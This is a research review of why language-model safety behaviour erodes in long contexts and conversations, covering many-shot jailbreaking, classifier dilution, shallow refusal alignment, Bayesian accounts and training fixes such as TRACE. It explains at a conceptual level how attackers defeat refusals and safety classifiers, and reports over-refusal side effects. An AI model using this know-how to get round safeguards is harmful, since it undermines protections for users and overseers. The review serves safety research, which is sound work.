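Oddly, models gained 11.9 points on average on tasks that were not in the training data, but only 1.3 on tasks that were. (The text describes five tasks of each kind, but the scores fit a split of six unfamiliar and four familiar, so one task may be in the wrong group.) A general shift towards caution could explain the larger gain on unfamiliar tasks. One of them, for instance, is to explain how a character in a crime novel committed a crime and got away with it, and refusal is scored as the safe answer. Many readers would call that over-refusal. The researchers checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and long-document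 ability, which would not detect over-refusal.

### The same answers without the long context

Almost any new safety data might have made these models more cautious, so the control is LongSafety-short, the version of the dataset without the long contexts. Huang and colleagues mixed each safety dataset, including the older HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, in equal parts with LongAlign, a general dataset of long-context tasks. This experiment covered only two of the six models.

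The table gives their scores on the long-context questions and on SALAD-Bench, a set of short harmful prompts strengthened with attack techniques. Higher scores mean safer behaviour on both.

| Safety data, mixed with LongAlign | Llama 3.1 8B, long contexts | Qwen2.5 7B, long contexts | Llama 3.1 8B, short attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no added training) | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
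| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety-short | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| LongSafety | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

This comparison comes closer to isolating length than any other work discussed here. Both groups have the same questions, replies and number of training steps, and both also practise reading long documents through LongAlign. The LongSafety-short group closely matches the situation in the distribution-shift argument, because its models learn helpful behaviour from long examples but safe behaviour only from short prompts.

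On the long-context questions, the long contexts added 4.1 points to Llama's score and 4.6 to Qwen's. But LongSafety-short accounted for 7.2 of Llama's total gain of 11.3 points and 7.6 of Qwen's 12.2, a little over 60% in each case. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long-context data cannot together produce long-context safety. Their results support a weaker claim, that the combination produces most, but not all, of the gain from their own dataset.

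HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, which are also short, changed the scores by −0.6 to +3.2 points. Replacing them with LongSafety-short added 4.0 to 8.3 points, so the choice of questions and answers mattered about as much as the long contexts, or more. Some of that gain must come from the several tasks that LongSafety-short shares with the test.

The remaining gap of 4 to 5 points is fairly uncertain. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the gap is about twice that. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because both groups answered the same questions, and the agreement between the two models is further evidence for the gap.

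A bigger difficulty is that removing the context shortens the prompt but also removes the harmful material around the question and, in some tasks, the statement the question is about. A cleaner control would keep the relevant passage and delete only the filler.

Adding the contexts raised the score on short attacks by 20 points for Llama and 21 for Qwen, several times the gain on long contexts. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but such a large gain on short prompts suggests that a lack of long examples wasn't the only problem. Perhaps the models learned to pick out a harmful request from the text around it, which would help at any length.

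This experiment also provides limited evidence about conversations. Only two of the eight training tasks use dialogues, and one of those places a safety dialogue after 10 to 30 unrelated ones, which is quite different from a single conversation that develops over sixty turns. Choosing a safe answer from a list is also easier than writing one. Huang and colleagues partly acknowledge this by naming the multiple-choice format as a limitation.

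### Noticing the harm

A model that answers a harmful request late in a long context may have failed to detect the harm. Huang and colleagues measured detection by counting how often a model chose either of the two answers that identify the danger. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B detected the danger in 63.0% of cases and chose the safe answer in about 69% of those. After training, it detected the danger in 72.4% of cases and chose the safe answer in 70% of those, so almost all of its improvement came from detecting danger more often. Qwen2.5 7B improved mostly by choosing the safe answer more often when it detected the danger, from 73% of those cases to 87%.

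Models have more trouble noticing harmful content in longer text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by asking them to list the harmful sentences in a text that also contained harmless ones. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. They also did poorly when harmful sentences were rare.

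Safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text for another system to block, are trained almost entirely on short text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested whether these classifiers miss harmful passages in long inputs because of the length itself or because harmless text dilutes the harm. When they surrounded a harmful passage with harmless text, the share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution.

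This is consistent with the distribution-shift argument, because a classifier's short training texts also don't include cases like one dangerous paragraph in 32,000 words of encyclopaedia articles. But it changes the remedy, because long training examples would need to contain a little harmful text among a lot of harmless text, and length alone wouldn't be enough.

### Safety with and without a document

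The separate *LongSafety* benchmark, by Lu, Cheng and colleagues, has models write their own replies. It pairs each harmful instruction with a related text from the internet, 5,424 words long on average. The researchers tested 16 models with the instruction alone and then with the text added. All 16 became less safe with the text, and only Anthropic's two Claude 3.5 models kept a safety rate above 55%.

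| Model | Safe with instruction alone | Safe with long text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

The scoring rule exaggerates the fall. With the long text, Lu and colleagues tested the instruction once before the text and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. For the instruction alone, one safe reply was enough. If Claude 3.5 Haiku were safe 89.9% of the time and the two replies were independent, both would be safe 80.8% of the time. That would account for most of its fall to 77.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives a fall from 74% to only 55%, far above its actual score of 13%. A model's two replies probably tend to agree, which would make the rule's effect smaller.

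Lu and colleagues also emphasise that safety on short prompts doesn't guarantee safety on long ones. Llama 3.1 8B was the second safest of the eight open models on short prompts and the second least safe on long ones. The rank correlation between the two tests was only about 0.1 for the open models, compared with about 0.9 for the eight closed models, whose ranking barely changed. Hu and colleagues report a similar gap between single-turn and multi-turn safety.

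Adding a document to an instruction changes the prompt's content as well as its length. Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in four models. In one experiment they kept the context length constant and compared random words, an unrelated text and a related one. All four models were least safe with the related text, but the safety of the two Llama models varied only slightly across the three contexts. In a second experiment they included varying amounts of texts longer than 8,000 words, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the amount of text increased.

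By contrast, the safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words or so of context and then changed little. Five hundred words isn't long even by the standards of the datasets in the previous section, so missing long examples can't explain that drop. Instead, a related document may make a harmful request look like an ordinary task. Missing long examples remain a plausible explanation for the Llama models.

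Yet even the Llama models could still refuse in long contexts. When Lu and colleagues added a strong safety instruction to the prompt, the long-text score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.4% to 84.4%, and that of GPT-4o from 40.4% to 95.2%. A defender of the distribution-shift argument could fairly reply that developers do train models to follow instructions in long contexts, so the instruction makes up for a missing habit of refusing. But that still means the models are able to refuse and lack only the habit. A strong instruction can also cause over-refusal, which these scores don't measure.

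### When short training does carry over

Preference training on short examples changed how Qwen models behaved in long contexts. If that happens routinely, the distribution-shift argument is much weaker. The three models that Yang and colleagues describe were trained on preference examples of at most 8,192 tokens. Their scores on LongBench-Chat, a test of replies to long-context questions, then rose from 7.32 to 8.08, from 8.56 to 8.76 and from 7.60 to 8.34. The earlier *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar benefit from reinforcement learning on short instructions alone. It gives two reasons for avoiding long ones: training on them takes a lot of computation, and few reward models give suitable scores for long-context tasks.

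This fits Meta's finding that preference optimisation on short examples did not harm Llama 3's long-context ability, and Li and colleagues' report that single-turn training reduced harmful replies in multi-turn attacks. But the Qwen and Meta results concern helpfulness and capability. Long pretraining and long fine-tuning examples had already supported helpfulness in long contexts, so preference training had something to build on. They may not have supported refusal in the same way.

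*LongPO* notes that, even on general tasks, abilities gained in short-context training can weaken in long contexts. It trains the model to keep its short-prompt preferences when the prompt is long. This beat ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation by more than ten points on both long and short tasks. *SoLoPO* (2025) similarly penalises differences between the reward for a good reply after a short prompt and after its long counterpart. Applying either method to refusals would test the distribution-shift argument well, because it would teach the model only that the same answer holds for long prompts.

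Nearly all the evidence for the argument comes from models released in 2024 or very early 2025. Newer models show much less erosion when the harmful request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. On average the models responded safely 100% of the time without a long context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, which accounts for more than half of the average decline. The scoring was lenient, counting only replies that fully carried out the request as failures, and developers may well have trained on requests from this benchmark.

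These results have two possible explanations. Developers may have added refusals of long prompts to their training data, in which case the remedy that Huang and colleagues proposed seems to have worked. Or they may have added none, and refusals learned on short prompts now carry over almost completely to long ones. Outsiders can't tell which, because the training data are secret. Length was in any case the smaller problem for these models. Fu and colleagues found that, even without a long context, the models responded safely only 52% to 60% of the time on average when they had to infer a harmful aim that wasn't stated outright.

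## The case that in-context learning overrides training of any length

If safe behaviour erodes because models learn from their context, adding long examples of refusals to the training data would do little to fix it. A model that can learn a useful task from examples in its context can also learn bad behaviour that way, so on this view safety training only raises the number of bad examples needed to cause it.

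The argument depends on two claims. The first is that models learn bad behaviour from the context by the same process they use to learn useful tasks. If the processes were separate, developers could remove the harmful one and keep the useful one. The second is that training doesn't change how quickly models learn from the context, however long the training examples are.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues measured how the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful replies fell as they added shots. One formula fitted every kind of bad behaviour they tested:

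NLL = C n^(−α) + K

NLL is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, so lower values are more dangerous. The number of shots is n. C, the intercept, sets the height of the curve when there are few shots (at one shot, NLL equals C + K). The slope, α, sets how fast NLL falls as shots are added, and if it is zero, extra shots have no effect. K is a floor that NLL approaches but never crosses. If K is zero, the formula becomes log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where changing C moves the line up or down and changing α tilts it.

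The advantage of NLL over a simple count of harmful replies is that it can register a change while those replies are still too rare to count. The counts for Claude 2.0 show why this matters:

| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
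| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A tester who stopped at eight shots would have concluded that the examples had almost no effect. The four negative log-likelihood (NLL) curves had similar slopes even though the content was very different. Changing the format of the examples moved the intercept but hardly changed the slope.

Anil and colleagues also used six public datasets of harmless logic, trivia and common-sense questions to test the model they had fine-tuned into Claude 2.0. The NLL of the correct answers again followed a power law. This is the main evidence that models learn bad behaviour and useful tasks by the same process, but it isn't very strong, since quite different processes can produce power laws.

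The evidence for the second claim comes from Anil and colleagues, who followed the curves through ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general dialogues. The intercept rose, so harmful replies became less likely with few shots, but the slope did not fall. They found that a change in how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible replies could explain only a small part of the intercept's rise under reinforcement learning.

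Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes, which suggests that a model becomes easier to corrupt as it gets better at learning. In the same paper, though, an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters showed a different pattern on two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Their results fitted a formula in which the slope was the same at every size and only the floor changed. The formula did not fit the results on a test of psychopathic answers, so the link between size and slope may depend on the task.

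### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any model. Suppose K is zero and the model counts as having failed once NLL falls to 2, which means that the harmful reply has a probability of about 14%. The number of shots needed is then

n = (C / 2)^(1/α)

With C = 8 and α = 0.25, the model fails at 4⁴ = 256 shots. Doubling C to 16 moves the failure to 8⁴ = 4,096 shots. Keeping C at 8 and halving α to 0.125 moves it to 4⁸ = 65,536.

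Both changes help a great deal, but whether the first is enough depends on how much text the model can read. The longest prompts Anil and colleagues used were nearly 70,000 tokens. If those were the ones with 205 shots, each shot took about 340 tokens. At that rate, 256 shots take about 87,000 tokens, 4,096 take 1.4 million and 65,536 take 22 million. The largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, so some models could already read 4,096 shots, but none could read 65,536. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might protect a model with a limited context, but warn that attackers can lower it again in other ways.

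Raising the floor, K, would also delay failure. If K were 1 instead of 0 in the first case, the model would fail at 4,096 shots, the same as after doubling C. If K were above 2, the model would never fail by this standard.

### Why the curve might have this shape

Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model of the mechanism in which one component of the network averages summaries of the shots, and the rest of the network turns that average into a reply. The average of n random shots varies around its long-run value with a variance proportional to 1/n. As n grows, the expected probability of a harmful reply approaches a limit, and the remaining gap also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

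Any changes safety training made to the individual summaries would leave that exponent the same, which fits the argument. Model size wouldn't change it either, yet Anil and colleagues found steeper slopes in larger models. They left testing this mechanism to future work.

The basic formula also fails at zero shots, where its first term becomes infinite. They therefore tried a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which levels off at both ends. The extra constant n_c sets the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend. This version fitted better with few shots, though they note that an extra constant tends to improve any fit.

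### The Bayesian account

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, first posted October 2024) uses probability theory to describe the model as if it were inferring what kind of text it is reading. The paper's formula covers any number of tasks, but two are enough here: text in which the assistant behaves harmfully (H) and text in which it behaves safely (S).

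Before any shots, the model gives these two possibilities prior probabilities ρ_H and ρ_S. Safety training makes ρ_H small.

Each shot of bad behaviour then has probability p_H of appearing in text of kind H and p_S of appearing in text of kind S. These probabilities are called likelihoods. Since p_H is larger than p_S, every such shot is evidence for H.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of H against S after n shots are

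odds = (ρ_H / ρ_S) × (p_H / p_S)^n

Each shot multiplies the odds by the same ratio. In logarithms, it adds the same amount:

log odds = log(ρ_H / ρ_S) + n log(p_H / p_S)

To predict the next reply, the model averages over the two possibilities, weighted by how probable each now is. The probability that the next example is another of the same harmful kind is therefore

(ρ_H p_H^(n+1) + ρ_S p_S^(n+1)) / (ρ_H p_H^n + ρ_S p_S^n)

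The derivation treats all shots as identical to keep the formula simple. Real examples differ in length and in how informative they are, so Arora and colleagues also multiply n by a fitted constant for how efficiently the model learns from each shot.

Suppose each shot doubles the odds of H. A model that starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 reaches even odds after 10 shots. If training lowers the starting odds by another factor of 1,024, the model reaches even odds after 20 shots, and each further reduction of that size adds only ten more. Under the power law, a higher intercept instead multiplies the number of shots needed.

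The two accounts differ greatly when they start from the same place. In the earlier example, NLL falls from 8 to 2 over 256 shots. In the Bayesian account, it falls in nearly a straight line over this range if harmful replies come almost entirely from H. A model that starts at 16 then needs roughly 340 more shots to reach 2.

| Illustrative change | Shots to failure, power law | Shots to failure, Bayesian account |
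|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 |
| Starting NLL doubles from 8 to 16 | 4,096 | About 600 |
| Learning from shots slows by half (α, or the evidence per shot) | 65,536 | 512 |

If the Bayesian account is right, training that only lowers the prior is close to useless against a determined attacker, and slowing learning from each shot raises the number of shots needed only in proportion. The two accounts would agree more closely if later shots provided less evidence than earlier ones. If evidence per shot shrank as 1/n, total evidence would grow with log n, and a lower prior would multiply the number of shots needed, much as a higher intercept does. Diminishing evidence seems plausible for real prompts, because the hundredth example of the same behaviour can't be as informative as the first.

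### What fine-tuning changed in small models

Arora and colleagues tested their formula on small models with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained the models from scratch on GINC, an artificial dataset produced by five random generators with different statistical patterns. Each generator supplies an equal share of the training text, so the true priors are known. To do well at test time, a model has to infer which generator produced the examples in its context.

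The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. When Arora and colleagues fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.114 for the bounded power law. This advantage depended on forcing many of the likelihoods to be equal, which they did to reduce the number of constants. Without that restriction, its error was 0.182, the worst of all.

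They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models on text from only one generator, and tested whether examples from the other four could bring back the suppressed patterns. With little fine-tuning, the prior moved strongly towards that one generator but the models' knowledge of the others stayed intact, so examples did bring the patterns back, as expected under this view.

More fine-tuning also changed the likelihoods, so the models gave less probability to text from the suppressed generators even when the context contained examples of it. This took about the same amount of data in models of every size, whereas the prior took longer to shift in larger models. Direct preference optimisation changed the likelihoods for all five generators, including the favoured one. As this training progressed, every formula fitted the curves less well.

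Even in the experiments that best support the argument, training could do more than lower the prior, but this took a lot of data. The largest fine-tuning runs used as much data as five full passes over the pretraining text, and no developer uses nearly that much for safety training. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuning of real models may be too small, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior. If they are right, the limit is practical and does not show that training of any length must fail.

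The evidence on real models comes from comparing two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Base, which had only pretraining, and Instruct, which Meta trained further as an assistant. The comparison used two reasoning tests, three personality tests and many-shot prompts built on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In the fitted formula, Instruct had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours than Base, but with enough shots the probability assigned to the unsafe kind of text rose to nearly 1 for both models.

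This comparison fits the claim that safety training changes only the starting point, but it covers one pair of models and depends on treating fitted constants as meaningful. Across seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Gemma families, the four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A logistic curve that isn't based on Bayesian reasoning had the lowest average error. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

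The same small difference in fit weakens one of their criticisms of Anil and colleagues. They argue that the averaging mechanism can't be the real one because formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better than the plain power law, but the improvement was small on these seven models.

### A theorem about rare behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved more generally that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back, and that prompt need not be long. The theorem does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so it would also apply after training on long conversations.

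It has three main assumptions:

- The model's probability for any text is a weighted mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The ill-behaved component has weight w, which may be tiny but is not zero.
- The two components remain distinguishable. However much ill-behaved text has come before, each further sentence of it carries on average more than β units of evidence about which component wrote it.
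- The ill-behaved component stays bad after every possible prompt. On a scale from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, its average score never rises above some negative number γ.

For any small margin ε, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The argument depends on the first term. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds log(1,000)/β, or about 7/β, to that term. With β = 20, roughly what Wolf and colleagues estimated in one test, that is about a third of a sentence. For the formula to require even 100 sentences at that value of β, w would have to be about e^(−2,000), a number with more than 800 zeros after the decimal point. The proof uses the same arithmetic as the Bayesian account, since each sentence from the ill-behaved component multiplies the odds in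 that component's favour.

The experiments tested the chat version of Llama 2 13B on behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. An ill-behaved component can't be extracted from a real model, so the experiments used a copy fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour as a stand-in. Text from that copy changed the chat model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the number calculated from the fitted constants. This shows that the process can happen in a real model, but the behaviours were far milder than helping with a crime, and safety training may have suppressed them less firmly.

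Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one, a finding that is worse for safety training than the theorem itself. They conjecture that training made the unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to recognise, so that each sentence of it has more effect.

A second version of the theorem shows that protective text placed before a prompt can't rule out misalignment. Such text only increases the length of the prompt needed to misalign the model, in proportion to its own length. In the paper's test, a standard protective text delayed misalignment by about one sentence.

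### Invented examples and real conversations

Ordinary conversations seldom contain bad examples for the model to copy. Anil and colleagues note that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not let users insert a false conversation history. In a real conversation, the model wrote the earlier replies itself, and most of them were probably safe.

According to the Bayesian account, those safe replies should protect the model. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of this for conversations. Early on, the model's replies most likely come from its well-behaved component, so each one is evidence for that component, and the user has to supply extra text to outweigh it. With the constants they measured for agreeableness, the proof guarantees that the user will elicit bad behaviour only if the user writes about one and a half extra sentences for every sentence the model writes. The user can still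 succeed eventually, and once the model has slipped, its bad replies become evidence for the badly behaved component.

If in-context learning is the whole explanation, a long, harmless conversation should leave refusals as strong as before or make them stronger. If refusals weaken, there must be another cause. The long documents that Lu, Cheng and colleagues used contained no misbehaving assistant to copy, yet the Llama models became less safe as the amount of text grew.

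Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, propose one such cause in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026). A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by weighing the relevance of all the earlier ones. If the good tokens in a conversation lie close to a bad answer in the model's internal map of meanings, each can pull the output towards that answer until the output suddenly switches, even with no earlier bad example. Their formula gives the number of good tokens before the switch.

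The tests so far are small. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula correctly predicted whether a model would switch at once, later or never in 19 of 21 cases, on seven small, older open models. It works less well when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a negation. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that Johnson and Huo also changed GPT-2's answers just by reordering the questions. GPT-2 never had safety training, so that result can't show how such training erodes. Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield who was not involved, told Live Science that the formula reduces a huge system to a single tiny component.

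### Ideal reasoners and actual models

The proofs describe a reasoner that never loses track of evidence, but real models do. Arora and colleagues found that many of their models got worse near the end of the context, so they left out the last 10%. A model that handles its ten-thousandth example badly may not follow the curve that far, which could make it either safer or less predictable.

There is also some reason to doubt the theorem's assumptions about the mixture. As Wolf and colleagues point out, any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the first assumption adds little by itself. The other two are much stronger, because they require the ill-behaved part of the particular split to stay distinguishable from the other part and to stay bad after every prompt, including prompts nobody has tried. The experiments with fine-tuned copies make this plausible for a few behaviours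 over short stretches of text, but they can't establish it for all behaviours or for contexts of 100,000 tokens.

### Bad examples as a warning sign

A person who found a hundred invented exchanges about weapons and fraud in a transcript would suspect a trick. A model could learn to draw the same conclusion. The Bayesian account can include this as a third possibility, A, in which someone has filled the context with bad examples as an attack and the right reply is a refusal.

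If bad examples are exactly as likely under A as under H, they rule out S, the ordinary safe text, but don't change how likely A is relative to H. Suppose training has made A 99 times more likely than H at the start. The probability of H then never exceeds 1%, however many shots follow, so training has given the power-law curve a floor K of at least 4.6. If bad examples were more likely under A than under H, additional shots would eventually make the model safer.

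One result from Anil and colleagues suggests that models can already make some use of this idea. They tested two defences that add text to the prompt. One put 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, which lowered the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. The evidence-counting view predicts roughly this, because 20 good examples should cancel about 20 bad ones. The other defence added the two short warnings described earlier and lowered the rate to 2%. It is hard to explain how two warnings could outweigh 205 examples if each passage counts only as one more sample of how the assistant behaves.

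The warning specified what the model should guard against, and training would have to make the model guard against it without a warning. The two attempts described earlier to train on many-shot prompts had conflicting results for the slope, and Anil and colleagues found no significant change in the floor K in theirs.

Teaching this suspicion need not damage useful in-context learning, since most legitimate tasks involve no harmful examples, but some do. A content moderator might show a model two hundred correctly labelled abusive messages and ask it to label the next one. A model that had learned to treat any long run of harmful text as an attack could refuse.

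## The case that length is not the main fault

In both the missing-examples and in-context learning explanations, safe behaviour erodes because of the amount of text before a request. Other researchers blame what safety training changes in a reply of any length, the number of tries a conversation gives an attacker, or the trouble models have with conversations in general. One earlier result already points away from length, since Huang and colleagues got over 60% of their improvement on long contexts from a version of their data without the long contexts.

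### Safety training that stops after a few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers started its replies with a few words of refusal, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to between 1% and 14%.

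A base model therefore already knows how to continue a refusal, and safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by changing only the opening. To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful replies and measured, at each position k, how far the trained model's predictions had moved from the base model's:

D_k = Σ_v π_trained(v | x, y_<k) · log [ π_trained(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

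Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful reply before token k, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. D_k is zero when the two models make the same predictions. In both model families, D_k was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The trained models had little protection once a harmful reply was under way. As the researchers gave them more of a harmful reply to continue, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

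The training methods help to explain this. In supervised fine-tuning, the rest of a refusal adds little to the loss because it is easy to predict after "I cannot". People who write safety examples also don't write responses that start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no training on how to continue after a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops a more formal version of this account. It assumes that the first few tokens determine whether a base model refuses or complies, and analyses how training could then change only those tokens.

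If this is right, adding long examples without changing the loss might only teach the model to open with a refusal in long contexts too. *ShallowDefend* argues that earlier turns in a conversation can make a compliant opening seem natural, and that nothing later in the reply stops the model from continuing to comply.

Although this explains why safety fails so completely once the opening is lost, it doesn't explain why a model loses the opening more often at turn ten than at turn one. Someone who blames missing examples could accept all of these findings and add that models learned the opening only for short contexts. Qi and colleagues tested single requests, so their measurements can't show whether that is true.

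There is better evidence that the training objective matters. *ShallowDefend* compares several training methods using the same multi-turn conversations. Llama 3.1 8B was safe in 59.9% of cases on average across five multi-turn tests before this training, 69.4% after direct preference optimisation and 75.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The paper's own method, in which the model writes a decision to comply or refuse before it replies, reached 90.4% or 92.9%, depending on the reward. It also roughly doubled over-refusal on one test, from 10% to over 20%. Every method used multi-turn data, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer could do without it.

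### TRACE: short examples and a different loss

Li and colleagues tried safety training without long or multi-turn examples. They used only 400 single-turn examples, each with a harmful request, a safe reply and a rejected reply. The safe replies are mostly stock refusals, with a median length of 14 words. Their method, TRACE, changes the training objective in three ways.

The first change gives some tokens of the safe reply more weight in the loss than others. To choose the weights, the researchers compare two frozen models: the original, and a copy whose weights someone has edited to suppress refusal. For the token y_j at position j they compute

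r_j = log π_original(y_j) − log π_edited(y_j)

G_j = r_j + λ G_(j+1)

The score r_j is high when the original model finds the token much more likely than the edited copy does, which suggests that the token is related to refusing. G_j adds the discounted scores of later tokens to r_j, with λ set to 0.5. Tokens with a G above the median for the reply generally gain weight, and those below it lose weight. Suppose "I" has a score of 1, "cannot" has 1.5 and everything after them has 0. Then G is 1.75 for "I" and 1.5 for "cannot", so "I" counts for more despite its lower score, because it leads to the refusal.

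The second change concerns the rejected reply, which direct preference optimisation treats as a whole, including its harmless words. TRACE instead picks out up to ten positions where training has most raised the rejected token's probability, or least lowered it, compared with the original model. At those positions the loss targets both the rejected token and the most likely alternatives, because a model that has only learned to avoid one harmful word can use another.

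The third change penalizes large gradients. The gradient is computed from the loss and guides the direction and size of each change to the weights. The penalty is meant to limit damage to the model's other abilities, which developers usually protect by mixing in harmless examples.

Li and colleagues compared TRACE with seven other methods, including supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, using the same 400 training examples for each. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, where lower is safer.

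| Model | Before this training | Best of the seven other methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.9% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47.1% | 54.7% | 34.4% |

TRACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. The most informative comparison is a smaller one on Llama 3.1 8B. Direct preference optimisation on the 400 examples left the average rate almost unchanged, at 58.9%. Adding only the token weights lowered it to 41.3%. Both runs used the same short examples, so the difference came from the training objective.

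Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. On a test of over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.5% of harmless prompts before training and 17.2% after TRACE. But caution doesn't account for all of it. When trained with a milder version of TRACE's penalty, the model refused 12.2% of the harmless prompts, and attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time. With the other method that came closest to that refusal rate, it refused 11.8%, and attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time.

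The results still need an independent check. The untrained Qwen3.5 27B and the untrained Llama 3.1 8B have the same seven rates to two decimal places, which is hard to believe of two unrelated models. For one of the other methods, six of the seven rates on Qwen3.6 27B also match those on Llama. TRACE's own rates don't repeat this way, but errors elsewhere in the tables could exaggerate its lead.

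The researchers also chose TRACE's settings by testing Llama on the same benchmarks they report. Those settings matter a lot, since changing λ from 0.5 to 0.9 raised Llama's average from 27.1% to 40.3%. The other four models used similar settings and also improved, which is somewhat more reassuring.

Even if the numbers hold up, they cover a limited range of lengths. Six of the seven attacks typically ran for three to ten turns, and the models could read at most 16,384 tokens. TRACE therefore shows that long data may be unnecessary for part of the gain in short and medium conversations, but it provides little evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens or prompts with hundreds of bad examples.

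Li and colleagues also give a condition under which short training should carry over. Suppose training divides the probability of an unsafe next token by e^Δ on a short request. Suppose also that moving from this request to a conversation with the same harmful aim changes that probability by a factor of at most e^ε, both before and after training. In the conversation, training then still divides the probability by at least

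e^(Δ − 2ε)

For example, if training makes the unsafe token 20 times less likely and the conversation can change its probability threefold, the guaranteed reduction is 20/9, or a little over twofold. If the conversation can change it fivefold, no reduction is guaranteed. The argument from missing examples amounts to claiming that ε grows with length. The researchers did not measure ε, and they accept that it may depend on the length of the attack.

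Results from the ordinary methods give that argument some support. Five of the seven raised Llama's average attack success rate from its level before training, and all seven raised Qwen3.6 27B's. With a standard training objective, short safety examples can evidently fail to carry over, or even make a model easier to attack.

### More turns, more tries

TRACE did worst against the one attack that ran much longer than the others, at about 70 turns per harmful request. That attack still succeeded 54% of the time on average. But Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if any turn produces a harmful reply, even if the model refuses afterwards. A constant 1.1% chance of failure at each turn would produce a 54% success rate over 70 turns with no erosion.

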